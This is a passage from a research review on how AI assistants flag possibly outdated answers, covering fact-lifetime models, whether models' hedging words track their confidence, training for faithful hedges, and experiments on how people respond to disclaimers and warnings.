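An error in the assumed lifetime of a fact affects the warning only if it moves the calculated probability across the threshold. In the officeholder example, an assistant that assumed an average lifetime of one year instead of four would calculate a 0.12 probability that the answer is still correct, instead of 0.55, and would flag the answer in either case. If it assumed 20 years, it would calculate 0.81 and not flag the answer. A threshold can therefore hide many errors that would be obvious in a printed percentage.

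For some questions, the right class depends on the circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games and then stays the same for years. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma two descriptions of the situation for each such question, each with a different correct class. Gemma was right on the first 47% of the time, on the second 45% of the time, and on both 14.8% of the time. If its successes had been independent, it would have been right on both about 21% of the time, so it seems to have kept the same estimate when the situation changed.

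The labels are uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B produced them by classifying each question 13 times. When its classifications differed, the researchers took this as evidence that the pace of change depends on context, but the model may sometimes have been inconsistent. Graduate students who checked 240 questions agreed with the labels 76% of the time, so even a perfect forecaster might not score much higher.

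### Do facts become safer with age?

The exponential formula assumes that a fact's risk of changing stays constant. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, argues that the risk usually falls. The argument uses a Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a fact survives to age t is

exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the timescale. If k is 1, the risk is constant and the formula is the exponential one. If k is below 1, older facts are less likely to change, and if it is above 1, they are more likely to. Karhade found values between 0.17 and 0.70 for content from 107 Wikipedia articles, and values below 1 for nine of ten groups of simulated patient records. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which patients receive on a fixed schedule.

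The risk that a fact will change can falsely appear to fall with age when a collection mixes short-lived and long-lived facts. Suppose that half the facts last one year on average and the other half 20 years, and that each fact's risk stays constant. In the first year, 34% of the facts change. In the second, 21% of the remaining facts change, and in the third 12%, because by then most of the short-lived facts have gone. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a paper about how AI agents fail on long tasks, warns of the same error and notes that demographers have long known about it.

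In Karhade's own check on simulated facts, the main statistical method got the direction of the trend wrong for one group. The true value of k was 1.2, so the risk of change rose with age, but the method estimated 0.90, which would mean that it fell. On Wikipedia, any sufficiently different wording counted as a change, so a fact could be recorded as changed when editors had only reworded a sentence that was still true.

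The evidence for using different rates for different kinds of facts is stronger. On Wikipedia, opening sentences lasted a median of 43 days, compared with ten years for the fields in an article's information box. In a search test on simulated data, ignoring age gave a standard ranking score of 0.274. Applying one rate to everything reduced the score to 0.015, because it ranked permanent facts low merely for being old. Separate rates raised it to 0.260, still slightly worse than ignoring age.

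### Surprises and scheduled changes

A method that relies on typical lifetimes will miss a stable fact that changes unexpectedly, such as the doctrine of deference to federal agencies, which the US Supreme Court overturned in 2024. If legal doctrines last 40 years on average, the formula gives a two-year-old answer an adjusted confidence of 0.86, which is too high to trigger a flag. About 95% of such doctrines would still stand after two years, so the missing flag isn't a calibration error, but a lawyer who asks about one of the others would get no warning. An assistant might reasonably use a stricter threshold where a mistake would be serious.

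Some misses could be avoided by counting from the date a fact became true. When asked about the last volcanic eruption in Iceland, Zhang and Choi's system had the 2010 eruption as its answer and predicted that this answer would stay correct for ten years. Only three years had passed since its training data ended, so the system left its confidence high, but a new eruption in March 2021 made the answer wrong. Counting the ten years from 2010 would have given 2020 and triggered a warning. The system didn't have the dates when facts became true, which matter a great deal unless the risk of a change is constant over time.

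The formula's errors are clearest for elected offices. Assuming an average of four years in office, it would give Tom Wolf's name an adjusted confidence of 0.81 in February 2023 for Llama-2, whose training data end in September 2022. That is high enough to avoid a flag, although Wolf's term as governor of Pennsylvania had ended in January. For a model whose training data end just after Josh Shapiro succeeded him, the formula would give Shapiro's name 0.55 in January 2025 and flag it, two years before his term was due to end.

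For an office like this, an assistant should base its warning on when the term ends. The chance that the answer still holds stays near 1 until then, when it drops to the chance of re-election, or to zero if the holder can't serve again. Zhang and Choi leave such regular changes to future work. Anthropic's instruction to add a caveat to answers about any current officeholder would put a warning on the outdated answer "Wolf", but also a needless one on the correct answer "Shapiro".

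### When a model does not know today's date

Every version of the calculation needs today's date, and a model that isn't given the date tends to assume that little time has passed since its training data ended. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked open models what year it was. They also had the models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there", where "was" implies that 1960 is in the past. After the models had been trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of their training data.

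A model that makes this assumption will treat its answers as nearly new. In the officeholder example, t would be close to zero, the adjusted confidence would stay near 0.90, and no flag would appear no matter how many years had passed.

Putting the date in the prompt only partly solves the problem. When van Adrichem and colleagues specified a year, the models stated it correctly 94.6% of the time, but their verb tenses implied that year only 1.7% of the time. Nobody has tested whether a model relies on the stated year or the implied one when it judges whether an answer is old. Ordinary software can avoid this uncertainty by calculating the time since the model's cutoff, so the model only has to estimate how long the fact is likely to last.

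## Whether a model's hedging words match its confidence

An assistant that calculates a 55% chance that an officeholder's name is still correct would likely show the user words such as "probably" or "this may have changed" instead of the number. Most assistants don't calculate a number, and the model produces the hedge along with the rest of the answer. Such a hedge helps a user choose which answers to check only if the model uses "probably" when it is fairly confident and "possibly" when it is less so.

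Researchers call a hedge *faithful* if it matches the model's own confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Their studies are about uncertainty in general, not warnings about outdated answers.

### How rarely models hedged in 2023

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic 284 multiple-choice questions between June and November 2023. When the models were given no instructions about certainty, only 5% of their answers expressed any certainty or uncertainty. The prompt ended with "Answer:", which encourages a single-letter reply, so the models may hedge more often in ordinary conversation.

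When prompted to express certainty or uncertainty, the models did so in about 65% of answers. Six of the nine models used expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", significantly more often than expressions of uncertainty. The wording was only a partial guide to accuracy. Answers worded as certain were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers worded as uncertain and 25% for random guessing.

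Zhou and colleagues traced the shortage of hedges to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In this stage of training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the versions without this stage expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the version with it expressed certainty more often. A public reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86.

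The human preferences behind such scores were much weaker. In the datasets used to train that reward model, expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the answers people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so people seem to have preferred plain statements to either. A reward model can turn a small preference into a large penalty, but the GPT-3 versions may also have differed in other ways that affected their wording.

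### Newer models without instructions to hedge

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models on ten datasets. They had one language model rate how certain each statement sounded, from 0 to 1, and called this its *decisiveness*. They estimated a model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how many of the new answers agreed with the original. For each response,

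faithfulness = 1 − average |decisiveness − confidence|.

They then averaged the scores, weighting every level of confidence equally. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its wording fits only the answers in which it has high confidence.

Without instructions to express uncertainty, average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Many answers contained no hedge, and their decisiveness stayed near 1 even when the model was very uncertain. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2, and the wording of the request made little consistent difference.

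These results also complicate the explanation based on human feedback. Ai2 releases versions of its open model Tülu 3 from several stages of training. Without instructions to hedge, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.40 for faithfulness before preference training, 0.40 after it and 0.38 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. With the best prompt for each dataset, the three scores were 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55. Preference training therefore made little difference to how faithfully this model hedged. However, these scores don't measure how often the model hedged, and developers may have changed their preference data since 2023.

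### How confident a model is when it writes "probably"

A model's hedges could be informative even if it used them differently from people. If a model always said "perhaps" when its confidence was high, users or software could learn to interpret the word that way. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, using 11 datasets that cover trivia, school science, common sense and several kinds of reasoning.

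For each sentence in an answer, Liu and Cohan asked the model the same question 20 more times. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each new answer was consistent with the sentence. A consistent answer counted as 1, an unclear one as 0.5 and an inconsistent one as 0. Liu and Cohan used the average as the model's confidence in the sentence. If 15 new answers were consistent and five were inconsistent, the confidence would be 0.75.

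A further model extracted the hedge from each sentence and grouped variants such as "possible" and "possibly". Liu and Cohan discarded sentences with more than one hedge and treated sentences with none as a category of their own. The value of a hedge on a dataset is then

value of hedge = average confidence over all sentences that contain it.

They used only hedges that occurred at least ten times. The table shows some of the values for Qwen3-32B.

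| Hedge | Films, books and people (PopQA) | Difficult trivia (SimpleQA) | Detecting invented answers (HaluEval) | School science (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

Qwen's confidence varied more with the subject of the question than with the hedge it used. It was more confident when it wrote "possibly" about school science than when it wrote "probably" about films and books. On difficult trivia, it was slightly more confident with "might" than with "probably".

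Within one dataset, the words carry some information. On PopQA, the standard deviation around each word's average is 0.16 to 0.18. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, a random sentence with "probably" has higher confidence than a random one with "possibly" about 75% of the time. For "probably" and "likely", the figure is only 55%, so a user could learn almost nothing from which of the two appeared.

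### How far a hedge's value carries over

To test whether these values are stable, Liu and Cohan calculated them on one set of questions and used them to predict the confidence of sentences answering other questions. The table gives the average error for new questions from the same dataset and from a different one. It also shows how closely the ranking of hedges agreed between datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

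| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Agreement in ranking | Agreement without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

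The error was larger on a different dataset for all 13 models. It more than doubled for GPT-5, so someone who learned what GPT-5's hedges mean on one subject would misjudge them on another. Each hedge's value also tended to be higher on datasets where GPT-5 was more accurate (average correlation 0.63).

The rankings look fairly consistent when unhedged sentences are included, but agreement falls for 11 of the 13 models when they are removed. Most of the consistency therefore comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For a user, the presence of a hedge is probably a better guide to the model's confidence than the choice of hedge.

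Gemini 3.1 Pro's small errors are less impressive than they look. Its hedges have very similar values, with a standard deviation of about 8% of their mean, so predicting the same confidence for every sentence would also produce small errors.

The system prompt may make the hedges look less informative than they are. It instructed models to give "only your hedged answer", which encourages a hedge even when a model's confidence is high. GPT-5 answered one science question with "Most likely, glucose", although its measured confidence was 0.90. It might use "most likely" more selectively without that instruction.

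The confidence measure also scores the whole sentence, including the hedge. Qwen's statement that it was "uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade" received a confidence of 1.00. If Qwen's other answers expressed the same uncertainty about his birthplace, they would be consistent with that statement without showing any confidence in Belgrade. Liu and Cohan found 98% agreement between the consistency judgements and human ones, but that doesn't show whether the judgements measure confidence in the underlying fact.

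### Warnings about dates were left out

In their extraction prompt, Liu and Cohan told the model not to extract phrases that mention a date or a knowledge base. In one worked example, the correct output for "As of 2022, the answer was no" is no hedge. Another instruction lists "not available in my current knowledge base" as a phrase to avoid. They wanted hedges that could appear in a sentence about any subject, which is a reasonable aim, but it excludes much of the wording that makes a warning about outdated information useful.

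A sentence whose only warning is "as of 2022" therefore counts as unhedged. If models use such phrases when they are less sure, some of their warnings are counted as unhedged. A second prompt, which groups similar hedges, shortens "may not have up-to-date information" to "may not have information". The shortened hedge no longer shows whether the model lacked a fact or suspected it had changed.

The study therefore can't show whether a model is less confident when it says "this may be out of date". Its results do apply to the words that often surround such a warning. They give a reason not to read much into "probably" in "This is probably still correct, but it may have changed since 2024", but no evidence about the rest of that sentence.

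### Putting a known probability into words

A system that calculates the chance that a fact has changed could have a language model choose the wording of its warning. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, on a similar task. They gave each model 100 simulated probability estimates for an event such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

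The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input again, but their phrases did not reliably follow the numbers. For example, a model might call one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely". The models were worse at describing the certainty of a prediction than the likelihood of an event. When they were given summary figures instead of the 100 estimates, they were less sensitive to the type of event, but their phrases still didn't match the numbers properly.

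The test of certainty was unusually demanding. Even the estimates for the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so a person might reasonably call all the predictions "highly certain". But the scoring penalises a model that leaves some phrases unused, even if they suit none of the cases.

Software could choose the hedging phrase from a fixed table that matches phrases to probabilities, so that a higher probability never received a weaker phrase. Users might still misunderstand the phrase.

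### Training a model to hedge faithfully

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use a fixed table of this kind to create training data. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, teaches a model to express the confidence it already has:

1. Ask the model each question ten times and keep all ten answers.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that do not contradict it. This share is the model's confidence.
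3. Find the corresponding hedge in the table. Confidence above 0.4 and up to 0.55 becomes "possible", up to 0.70 "likely", up to 0.80 "quite likely", up to 0.90 "very likely" and anything higher "certain".
4. Have another model work the hedge into the answer, or add a phrase such as "It is likely" at the end.
5. Train the original model on the hedged answers.

Suppose that seven of the ten answers name one film director and three name another. For each of the seven, six of the other nine agree, which gives a confidence of 0.67 and the hedge "likely". For each of the three, two of the other nine agree, which gives 0.22 and "unlikely". Because the training data keep all ten answers, the model learns to hedge the two names differently but not which director is correct, and it should continue to give the names in about the same proportions.

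The main tests used the 13-billion-parameter version of Ai2's OLMo 2. On PopQA, its faithfulness was 0.52 with an ordinary prompt, 0.58 when the prompt asked for hedges, and 0.78 after training on answers that had the hedge worked into the sentence. The gains carried over to two other question sets, where the trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Putting the hedge at the end of the answer worked less well, with scores of 0.73 or 0.74.

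The trained model's wording can be odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This may accurately reflect the model's confidence if its answers are split among many names, but a reader would take it as a denial rather than an answer. Saying that it did not know would be clearer.

Liu and colleagues obtained similar gains without training. Their method, MetaFaith, uses a language model to write a system prompt that describes the assistant as good at judging its own confidence and gives examples of hedges. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness was 0.57 with a simple request for hedges and 0.75 with MetaFaith. It was 0.68 or 0.69 with only the examples and 0.72 with only the description, so each part alone produced most of the gain. Human judges preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the simple request 83% of the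 time.

### A constant hedge would score 0.75

Eikema and colleagues describe a faithfulness score of 0.5 as the result when wording has no connection with confidence. This is correct for a model that always sounds certain, but not for one that always sounds moderately unsure. Suppose that a model attaches a hedge with a decisiveness of 0.5, such as "it is possible that", to every answer. If its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between the two is 0.25, so

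faithfulness = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Adding the same hedge to every answer amounts to a generic disclaimer, but it would score 0.75, which is higher than most of the results in either paper and only slightly below OLMo's 0.78. If every level of confidence is represented, a score above 0.75 does require the wording to vary with confidence, but a rise from 0.52 to 0.75 could come entirely from the repeated hedge.

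That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The training examples give different hedges to different answers, and the trained model wrote "very likely" for Woody Allen as the director of *Anything Else* but "unlikely" for Elsley. However, the score alone can't show how much the hedges help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers would need to report the AUROC or a similar measure of ranking to show that.

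Prompts may make hedging more uniform. Liu and Cohan tried a MetaFaith-style prompt that described the model as good at judging its own confidence but left out the example hedges. It made the values of different hedges more alike in all four models they tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, their standard deviation fell from 29% to 13% of their mean. A prompt can therefore make answers sound suitably cautious while making the choice of hedge less informative.

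### Faithful wording for an outdated fact

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning has the same weakness as semantic entropy, because it counts an answer as confident if the model always repeats it, even when the answer is outdated. If a model names Tom Wolf in all ten answers, the table produces "It is certain that Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania." That sentence is faithful to the model's confidence, but it is wrong for anyone who asks after January 2023. It is also more misleading than the unhedged answer "Tom Wolf", because the training has added an explicit claim of certainty.

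The tests would not reveal this problem. Researchers in this field usually limit PopQA to questions about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors, birthplaces and occupations. Apart from occupations, these facts almost never change, so a model can score well without being tested on questions whose answers have changed.

Lowering a model's stated confidence to account for a fact's age would make its wording more accurate but less faithful to the model's own confidence. In the earlier officeholder example, a model was 90% confident in a name, but allowing for two years of possible change reduced the chance that the name was still correct to 55%. Eikema and colleagues' table translates 90% as "very likely" and 55% as "possible". If each term's decisiveness equals its percentage, "very likely" scores 1 for faithfulness, while "possible" scores 1 − |0.55 − 0.90| = 0.65. Training that rewards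 faithfulness would therefore discourage the more accurate hedge.

An assistant can avoid the conflict by expressing the two kinds of doubt separately, as in "It was very likely Wolf in September 2022, but the office may have changed hands since." Faithfulness training can improve only the first clause, which expresses the model's confidence in its answer for a past date. The second clause depends on how long people usually hold the office.

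## How people respond to a disclaimer on every answer

An accurate warning helps only if people act on it. Researchers have mostly tested generic disclaimers as warnings about mistakes of any kind, so the evidence applies only indirectly to warnings about outdated answers.

### Logic questions and jars of beans

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether a disclaimer helps people judge advice from GPT-4o. They recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. About half used AI chatbots at least once a week, and 30% rarely or never did. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas in one glass jar and jellybeans in another.

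Participants answered each question alone, then read the advice and answered again. Half of the LSAT advice was right. Bo and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the advice:

- an answer with an explanation;
- the same text with a disclaimer at the end, which began "Remember to verify this information" and added that the assistant might not know the full context;
- the same text with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink;
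- an explanation that implied the answer without stating it.

The researchers measured reliance only where a participant's first answer differed from the advice, since otherwise there was no choice to make. The table shows how often participants then switched to the advice on the LSAT questions. The last two columns are calculated from those rates and show how often participants would decide correctly if 50% or 80% of the advice were right. A correct decision means switching to right advice or ignoring wrong advice.

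| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions, 50% right | Correct decisions, 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 55% | 62% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 64% | 68% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 57% | 54% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 61% | 59% |

With the disclaimer, participants followed wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often. Bo and colleagues summarised the two rates as

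appropriate reliance ratio = share who followed right advice / share who followed wrong advice,

which is 1 if people can't tell right advice from wrong. The ratio was 1.17 with plain advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer, the only version that improved it significantly (p = 0.04).

This result is fragile because each group had only about 64 cases where the advice was right and the first answer wrong, so the difference between 66% and 71% is about three answers. Bo and colleagues also compared this ratio twelve times, using three versions of the advice on the LSAT and on three measures of the jar estimates. Only one comparison was significant, and chance could easily produce one such result in twelve.

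### When people also reject right answers

Suppose a user of the hypothetical assistant from the beginning, which gives 80 current answers and 20 outdated ones, accepts 90% of both kinds. The user makes 26 mistakes, accepting 18 outdated answers and rejecting 8 current ones. If a disclaimer makes the user warier of every answer and acceptance falls to 80% for both kinds, the user makes 32 mistakes, accepting 16 outdated answers and rejecting 16 current ones. The disclaimer reduces overreliance, but it leaves the user worse off unless accepting an outdated answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a current one.

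Highlighting had a similar effect in the LSAT test. Participants followed wrong advice 18 percentage points less often than with plain advice, but also right advice 14 points less often, although the second difference could be due to chance. This is a small improvement if half the advice is right, but a loss if 80% is right. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong therefore makes general caution look more useful than it would be with an assistant that is usually right.

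The ratio can also make a warning look more useful than it is. If half the advice were right and a warning lowered the plain-advice rates of 66% and 56% by 20 points each, the ratio would rise from 1.18 to 1.28, but people would make no more correct decisions.

On the jars, the disclaimer seems to have made people more cautious without making them better at judging the advice. Bo and colleagues measured how far each participant moved towards it:

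weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 300, reads advice of 500 and settles on 400 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The disclaimer group gave the advice significantly less weight than the plain group. When the advice was no better than their own estimate, 53% of the disclaimer group moved more than halfway towards it, compared with 61% of the plain group. When the advice was better, 74% of the disclaimer group and 80% of the plain group did so. The disclaimer group was therefore 1.38 times as likely to move more than halfway when the advice was better, almost the same ratio as the plain group's 1.32.

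The disclaimer may have worked better on the LSAT because people could check that advice by rereading the question and thinking about the argument, whereas they couldn't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar. Bo and colleagues suggest other reasons, including the longer advice in the jar task. If being able to check is what matters, outdated facts are more like the jars, because a reader can't tell from the sentence "Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania" whether he still is.

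Bo and colleagues left out factual questions and asked participants not to consult outside sources, so participants who read the reminder to verify information could do so only by thinking. A disclaimer might do more good when people can easily search for the answer. But ordinary users often ask an assistant without first trying to answer the question themselves, and Bo and colleagues expect such users to rely on it more readily than their participants did.

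### Effects on accuracy and confidence

The disclaimer did not significantly improve participants' final answers on either task. Across all versions, LSAT accuracy rose from 36% to 46% after people saw the advice. It would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's. Average error on the jars was 46% before the advice and 47% after it.

People who get better at judging advice don't necessarily give better answers, because they may reject one wrong answer and still end up with another. Likewise, a user can doubt that Wolf is still governor without knowing who replaced him.

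Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after the advice. On the LSAT, confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones. Among people who followed the advice, only the disclaimer group gained significantly less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right. The disclaimer showed no such benefit on the jar task.

### Warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes

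*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's standard notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three patient descriptions and chose between two possible diagnoses for each. The researchers then showed them an argument for the other diagnosis and attributed the argument to ChatGPT. One group also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

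*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, reports that the notice did not change how students responded to the advice. But the trial's researchers had deliberately included signs of both diagnoses in every case, so a student who switched was not clearly making a mistake. The trial therefore can't show whether the notice would help students reject wrong advice.

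Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they reviewed. They separate three steps that a warning might affect: suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it, and deciding whether to use it. Most of the studies measured only the last step, so when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored it, took it seriously but didn't check the answer, or checked and missed the error.

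One of the reviewed experiments, by Spearing and colleagues (2025), measured attitudes separately from effects. Discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but didn't reduce the influence of specific AI-generated false claims. Blanchard and colleagues see a similar pattern in Bo and colleagues' work, which they describe as evidence that warnings change awareness more easily than behaviour. That reading doesn't fit well, since Bo and colleagues' LSAT disclaimer did change behaviour and their experiment didn't measure awareness separately.

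More specific disclaimers seem more promising. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues (2023), descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. A comparable notice about outdated answers would list the risky subjects, such as officeholders, prices and tax rates, instead of warning that any answer might be out of date. The same notice could still appear on every answer, but it would give readers some help in deciding which answers it applies to.

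A general warning can also make people doubt information that is correct. In *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (2020), a simple warning seemed to make participants more aware that correlation does not prove causation, but it also seemed to make reasonable answers less plausible to them.

In an experiment on news headlines, Clayton and colleagues (2020) compared general warnings with tags on particular headlines. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) reports that a "disputed" or "rated false" tag reduced belief in false information more than a general warning did. The tags didn't affect how accurate people thought the untagged headlines were, whereas general warnings affected belief in both true and false headlines. This favours flags on specific answers, provided the flags are accurate. An assistant's estimate of whether its own answer is outdated will often be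 less reliable than a fact-check label, which usually depends on expert human judgement.

### A disclaimer that seems honest

A disclaimer could even increase trust if readers take it as a sign that the assistant is honest about its limits. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports some comments of this kind, including one from a participant who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information.

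In Todkar's study, 52 people, most of them young and highly educated, rated short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Each text had either no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. Across the 378 usable ratings, placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them.

| Placement | Average influence, from 1 to 5 |
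|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 3.12 |
| Small, at the end | 3.23 |
| Bold, at the end | 3.40 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |

In the first row, people who had seen no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12, almost as high as people who had seen one. They may have been thinking of disclaimers on earlier texts, or chosen a number near the middle because the question made no sense. Either way, this problem with the question makes the other ratings hard to interpret.

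The paper's data don't establish the claim in its subtitle that disclaimers "create overconfidence". A study testing that claim would have to compare trust in the same texts with and without a disclaimer, and then compare that trust with the texts' accuracy. Todkar doesn't report trust by disclaimer condition or measure accuracy. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, but it could have been higher or lower without the disclaimers. The comments show that some readers can take a disclaimer as reassurance, but not how common this is or whether it changes what people do.

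Todkar also suggests that people had learned to ignore banners, citing scores of 3.11 for AI texts with a banner and 3.12 for those with no disclaimer. A difference of 0.01 can't support that explanation, and the study didn't test whether attention fell over time.

### What repetition does to attention

Bo and colleagues suspect that disclaimers work best on new users or in short interactions, such as when students occasionally use a tutoring chatbot. Their participants saw the disclaimer just four times, so the experiment can't show what would happen after several hundred answers. They found no link between how often people used chatbots and how much they relied on the advice, but they don't report whether the disclaimer worked better on people with less experience.

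Their concern comes from research on alarm fatigue, in which people who hear many false alarms learn to ignore them. A related process is *habituation*, a decline in response to something a person sees or hears repeatedly. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes an experiment that recorded people's brain activity while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centre fell significantly as the warnings were repeated.

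Habituation can also spread from one warning to another. In another study the paper describes, people who recognised a warning from a website they trusted were less likely to read a similar warning on a different site. If this applies to assistants, a user who has learned to skip a generic disclaimer such as "My information may be out of date" may also skip an answer-specific flag such as "This office may have changed hands since 2024", especially if both appear in the same place and style.

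People's attention to a repeated warning recovers after a period without it, which gives an assistant a reason to leave warnings off answers that don't need them. Changing a warning's appearance can also slow the decline in attention as people see it repeatedly.

This evidence comes from security warnings, which often interrupt what someone is doing. A line of small text below a chat window is easier to ignore from the start, so attention to it may fall less with repetition. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a field study of warnings about AI risks inside ChatGPT and Claude, also points to habituation and recommends prioritizing serious concerns and limiting repetition. It acknowledges that only longer trials can show whether these measures keep people's attention once the novelty wears off.

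### Cutoff notices and labels on old news

No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond to a notice about an assistant's knowledge cutoff. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed tested this. It is therefore unknown whether a notice such as "My knowledge ends in May 2026" makes users check more answers, or whether they check the ones that need it.

*Sword and Shield* (2025) studied how people use a chatbot when dealing with disinformation, but it did not test a disclaimer. Participants noticed some outdated or incorrect answers and trusted the chatbot less. Their trust also depended on what they already knew, which suggests that they would have missed outdated answers on unfamiliar subjects. An accurate disclaimer would have been hard to write, because nobody had published the model's cutoff and the researchers could place it only between September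 2021 and January 2024.

News organisations have more experience of warning people about old information. The BBC's *Guardian to flag old news on social media* explains that links on social media often show an article's headline and picture but not its date, so old stories can spread as if they were new. During the 2020 US presidential campaign, a 1987 *New York Times* headline about Joe Biden withdrawing from the presidential race circulated on Facebook.

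The *Guardian* began labelling old articles in April 2019. The journalism site Nieman Lab reports that a 2015 story carried the label "This article is more than 3 years old" on a bright yellow background. The newspaper also added the publication year to the pictures that appear with shared links. It made these changes after far-right Facebook pages responded to the Christchurch mosque shootings by sharing a five-year-old story about a church bombing in Pakistan without mentioning its age.

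Chris Moran, the *Guardian*'s head of editorial innovation, told Poynter (2022), a journalism institute, that the date on the pictures essentially solved the problem overnight. He said the newspaper had not since seen a spike in Facebook traffic to an old article that people were sharing misleadingly. This is encouraging, but it is an editor's before-and-after account with no comparison group. Such spikes may also have been rare, and Facebook could have changed which posts it promoted. The *New York Times* began adding labels to links in October 2020, and one of its editors reported that fears of losing readers had not come true. She gave no figures on whether people stopped mistaking old stories for new ones.

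In June 2020, Facebook introduced its own notice, which appeared when someone clicked the share button on a news article more than 90 days old. The person could still share the article. Hegeman (2020), in *Providing People With Additional Context About Content They Share*, cited internal research showing that an article's timeliness helps people decide what to read, trust and share. The announcement came out as the rollout began and contains no results, so it doesn't show whether fewer people shared old articles. The notice does have one clear advantage over a disclaimer below every answer, because it appeared just as the person was about to share.

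All of these labels are selective. The *Guardian* put its labels only on news stories because Moran feared that putting dates on everything would risk "blinding people to when it is most important".

Canada's *Globe and Mail* uses a banner to warn that a story may contain outdated information, but it uses keywords to exclude explainers and other articles that stay useful. These newspapers separate lasting content from changeable content, much as EG-E5 does with questions.

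A newspaper can also give the exact publication date of each article. A reader who sees "1987" beside a headline about a presidential campaign can tell that the article is old. An assistant's answer has no publication date, and the stated cutoff can be years later than the text that the model learned the answer from. Even if the *Guardian*'s labels worked as well as Moran believes, a cutoff notice on every answer would give readers much less information about the answer's age.

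## How readers respond to uncertainty stated in an answer

A hedge inside an answer is harder to skip than a notice below it, because people come to it while reading the answer. Two experiments measured the effects of such hedges. One compared different wordings, and the other compared readers' beliefs about answers with the model's own confidence. Both tested expressions of general uncertainty, not warnings that an answer might be out of date.

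### Medical questions with hedges placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, analysed responses from 404 people in the United States recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory, and could use any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

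- The control group (104 people) saw the answers without hedges.
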